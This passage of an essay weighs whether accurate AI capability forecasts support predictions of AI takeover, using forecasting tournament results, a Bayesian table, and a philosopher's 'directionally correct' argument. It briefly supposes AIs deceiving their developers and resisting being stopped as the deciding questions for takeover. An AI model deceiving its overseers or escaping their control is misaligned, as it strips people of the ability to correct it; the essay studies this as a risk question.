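Multiplying the ratios between the columns makes the four results together about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because the four tests all benefited from the same improvements in language models and so are not independent. Some proponents' forecasts were closer to what happened. Yudkowsky gave the Olympiad result at least a 16% chance in a public disagreement with Christiano, who gave it 8%, though even 16% means he thought it would probably not happen.

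The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the specialists' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. So the same people underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in industrial equipment. This is based on only four questions about AI and two about energy, but it fits the pattern in the older studies.

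Proponents can also point to a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about how AI would develop up to 2026. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says it has held up surprisingly well. The story is impressive because Kokotajlo committed to details in advance. But people remember it because it did well, and a fair test would include the other stories proponents wrote that year. Kokotajlo's later *AI 2027* has a mixed record so far.

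### Does a good record on capabilities support a takeover?

Kokotajlo's 2021 story ends without a takeover, and none of the tournament's results so far concerns one. Successful predictions about capabilities still give takeover forecasts some support, because a takeover requires very capable AI. That support is weaker if other views would have led people to expect the same results.

Suppose someone starts with these three possibilities and then sees rapid progress in AI. That progress is ten times as likely under either fast possibility as under the slow one.

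| Possibility | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 60% | 13% |
| AI progress is fast, without a takeover | 35% | 76% |
| AI progress is fast, with a takeover | 5% | 11% |

The chance of a takeover more than doubles. But if progress is fast, no takeover is still seven times as likely as a takeover. More Olympiad medals cannot change that ratio, because fast progress makes them equally likely whether or not a takeover follows. Even if fast progress were certain, the chance of a takeover would rise only to 12.5%. A proponent who wants to raise it further needs evidence about something else, such as whether AIs deceive their developers or whether people could stop one that did.

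The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' accuracy on short-term questions was related to their views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test was weak, because only 38 of the 172 questions had answers and many of those were not about AI. Still, neither proponents nor critics can use the result to claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

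### Right about the direction?

Williams calls himself a sceptic but thinks sceptics should concede more than they usually do. He says the people he affectionately calls the "crazy AI people" make three claims about the next few years: AI will automate most of the work of improving AI, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks it is reasonable to start by assigning these claims a low probability, since crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

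Evidence can raise a low starting probability, though, and Williams points to the trends in AI, the well-informed people who take the claims seriously, and the forecasting record. He knows of no decisive argument against the claims. In his view, the objections show at most that proponents are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the changes to society more gradual. The best objections do not deny that AI is heading in the direction proponents describe.

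That fairly describes the dispute over his three claims, but none of them is that AI will take over. All three could be true even if several AIs keep one another in check, as Hanson expects, or if an AI still needs people to run its power stations. Such objections are not about how fast AI improves, so the fact that proponents were right about the Mathematical Olympiad does not answer them.

Speed also matters when the claim is that a takeover will be fast. If proponents are right about the direction but wrong by a factor of ten about the pace, a process they expected to take six months would take five years. They would then be defending a slow takeover, which people would have more chances to discover.
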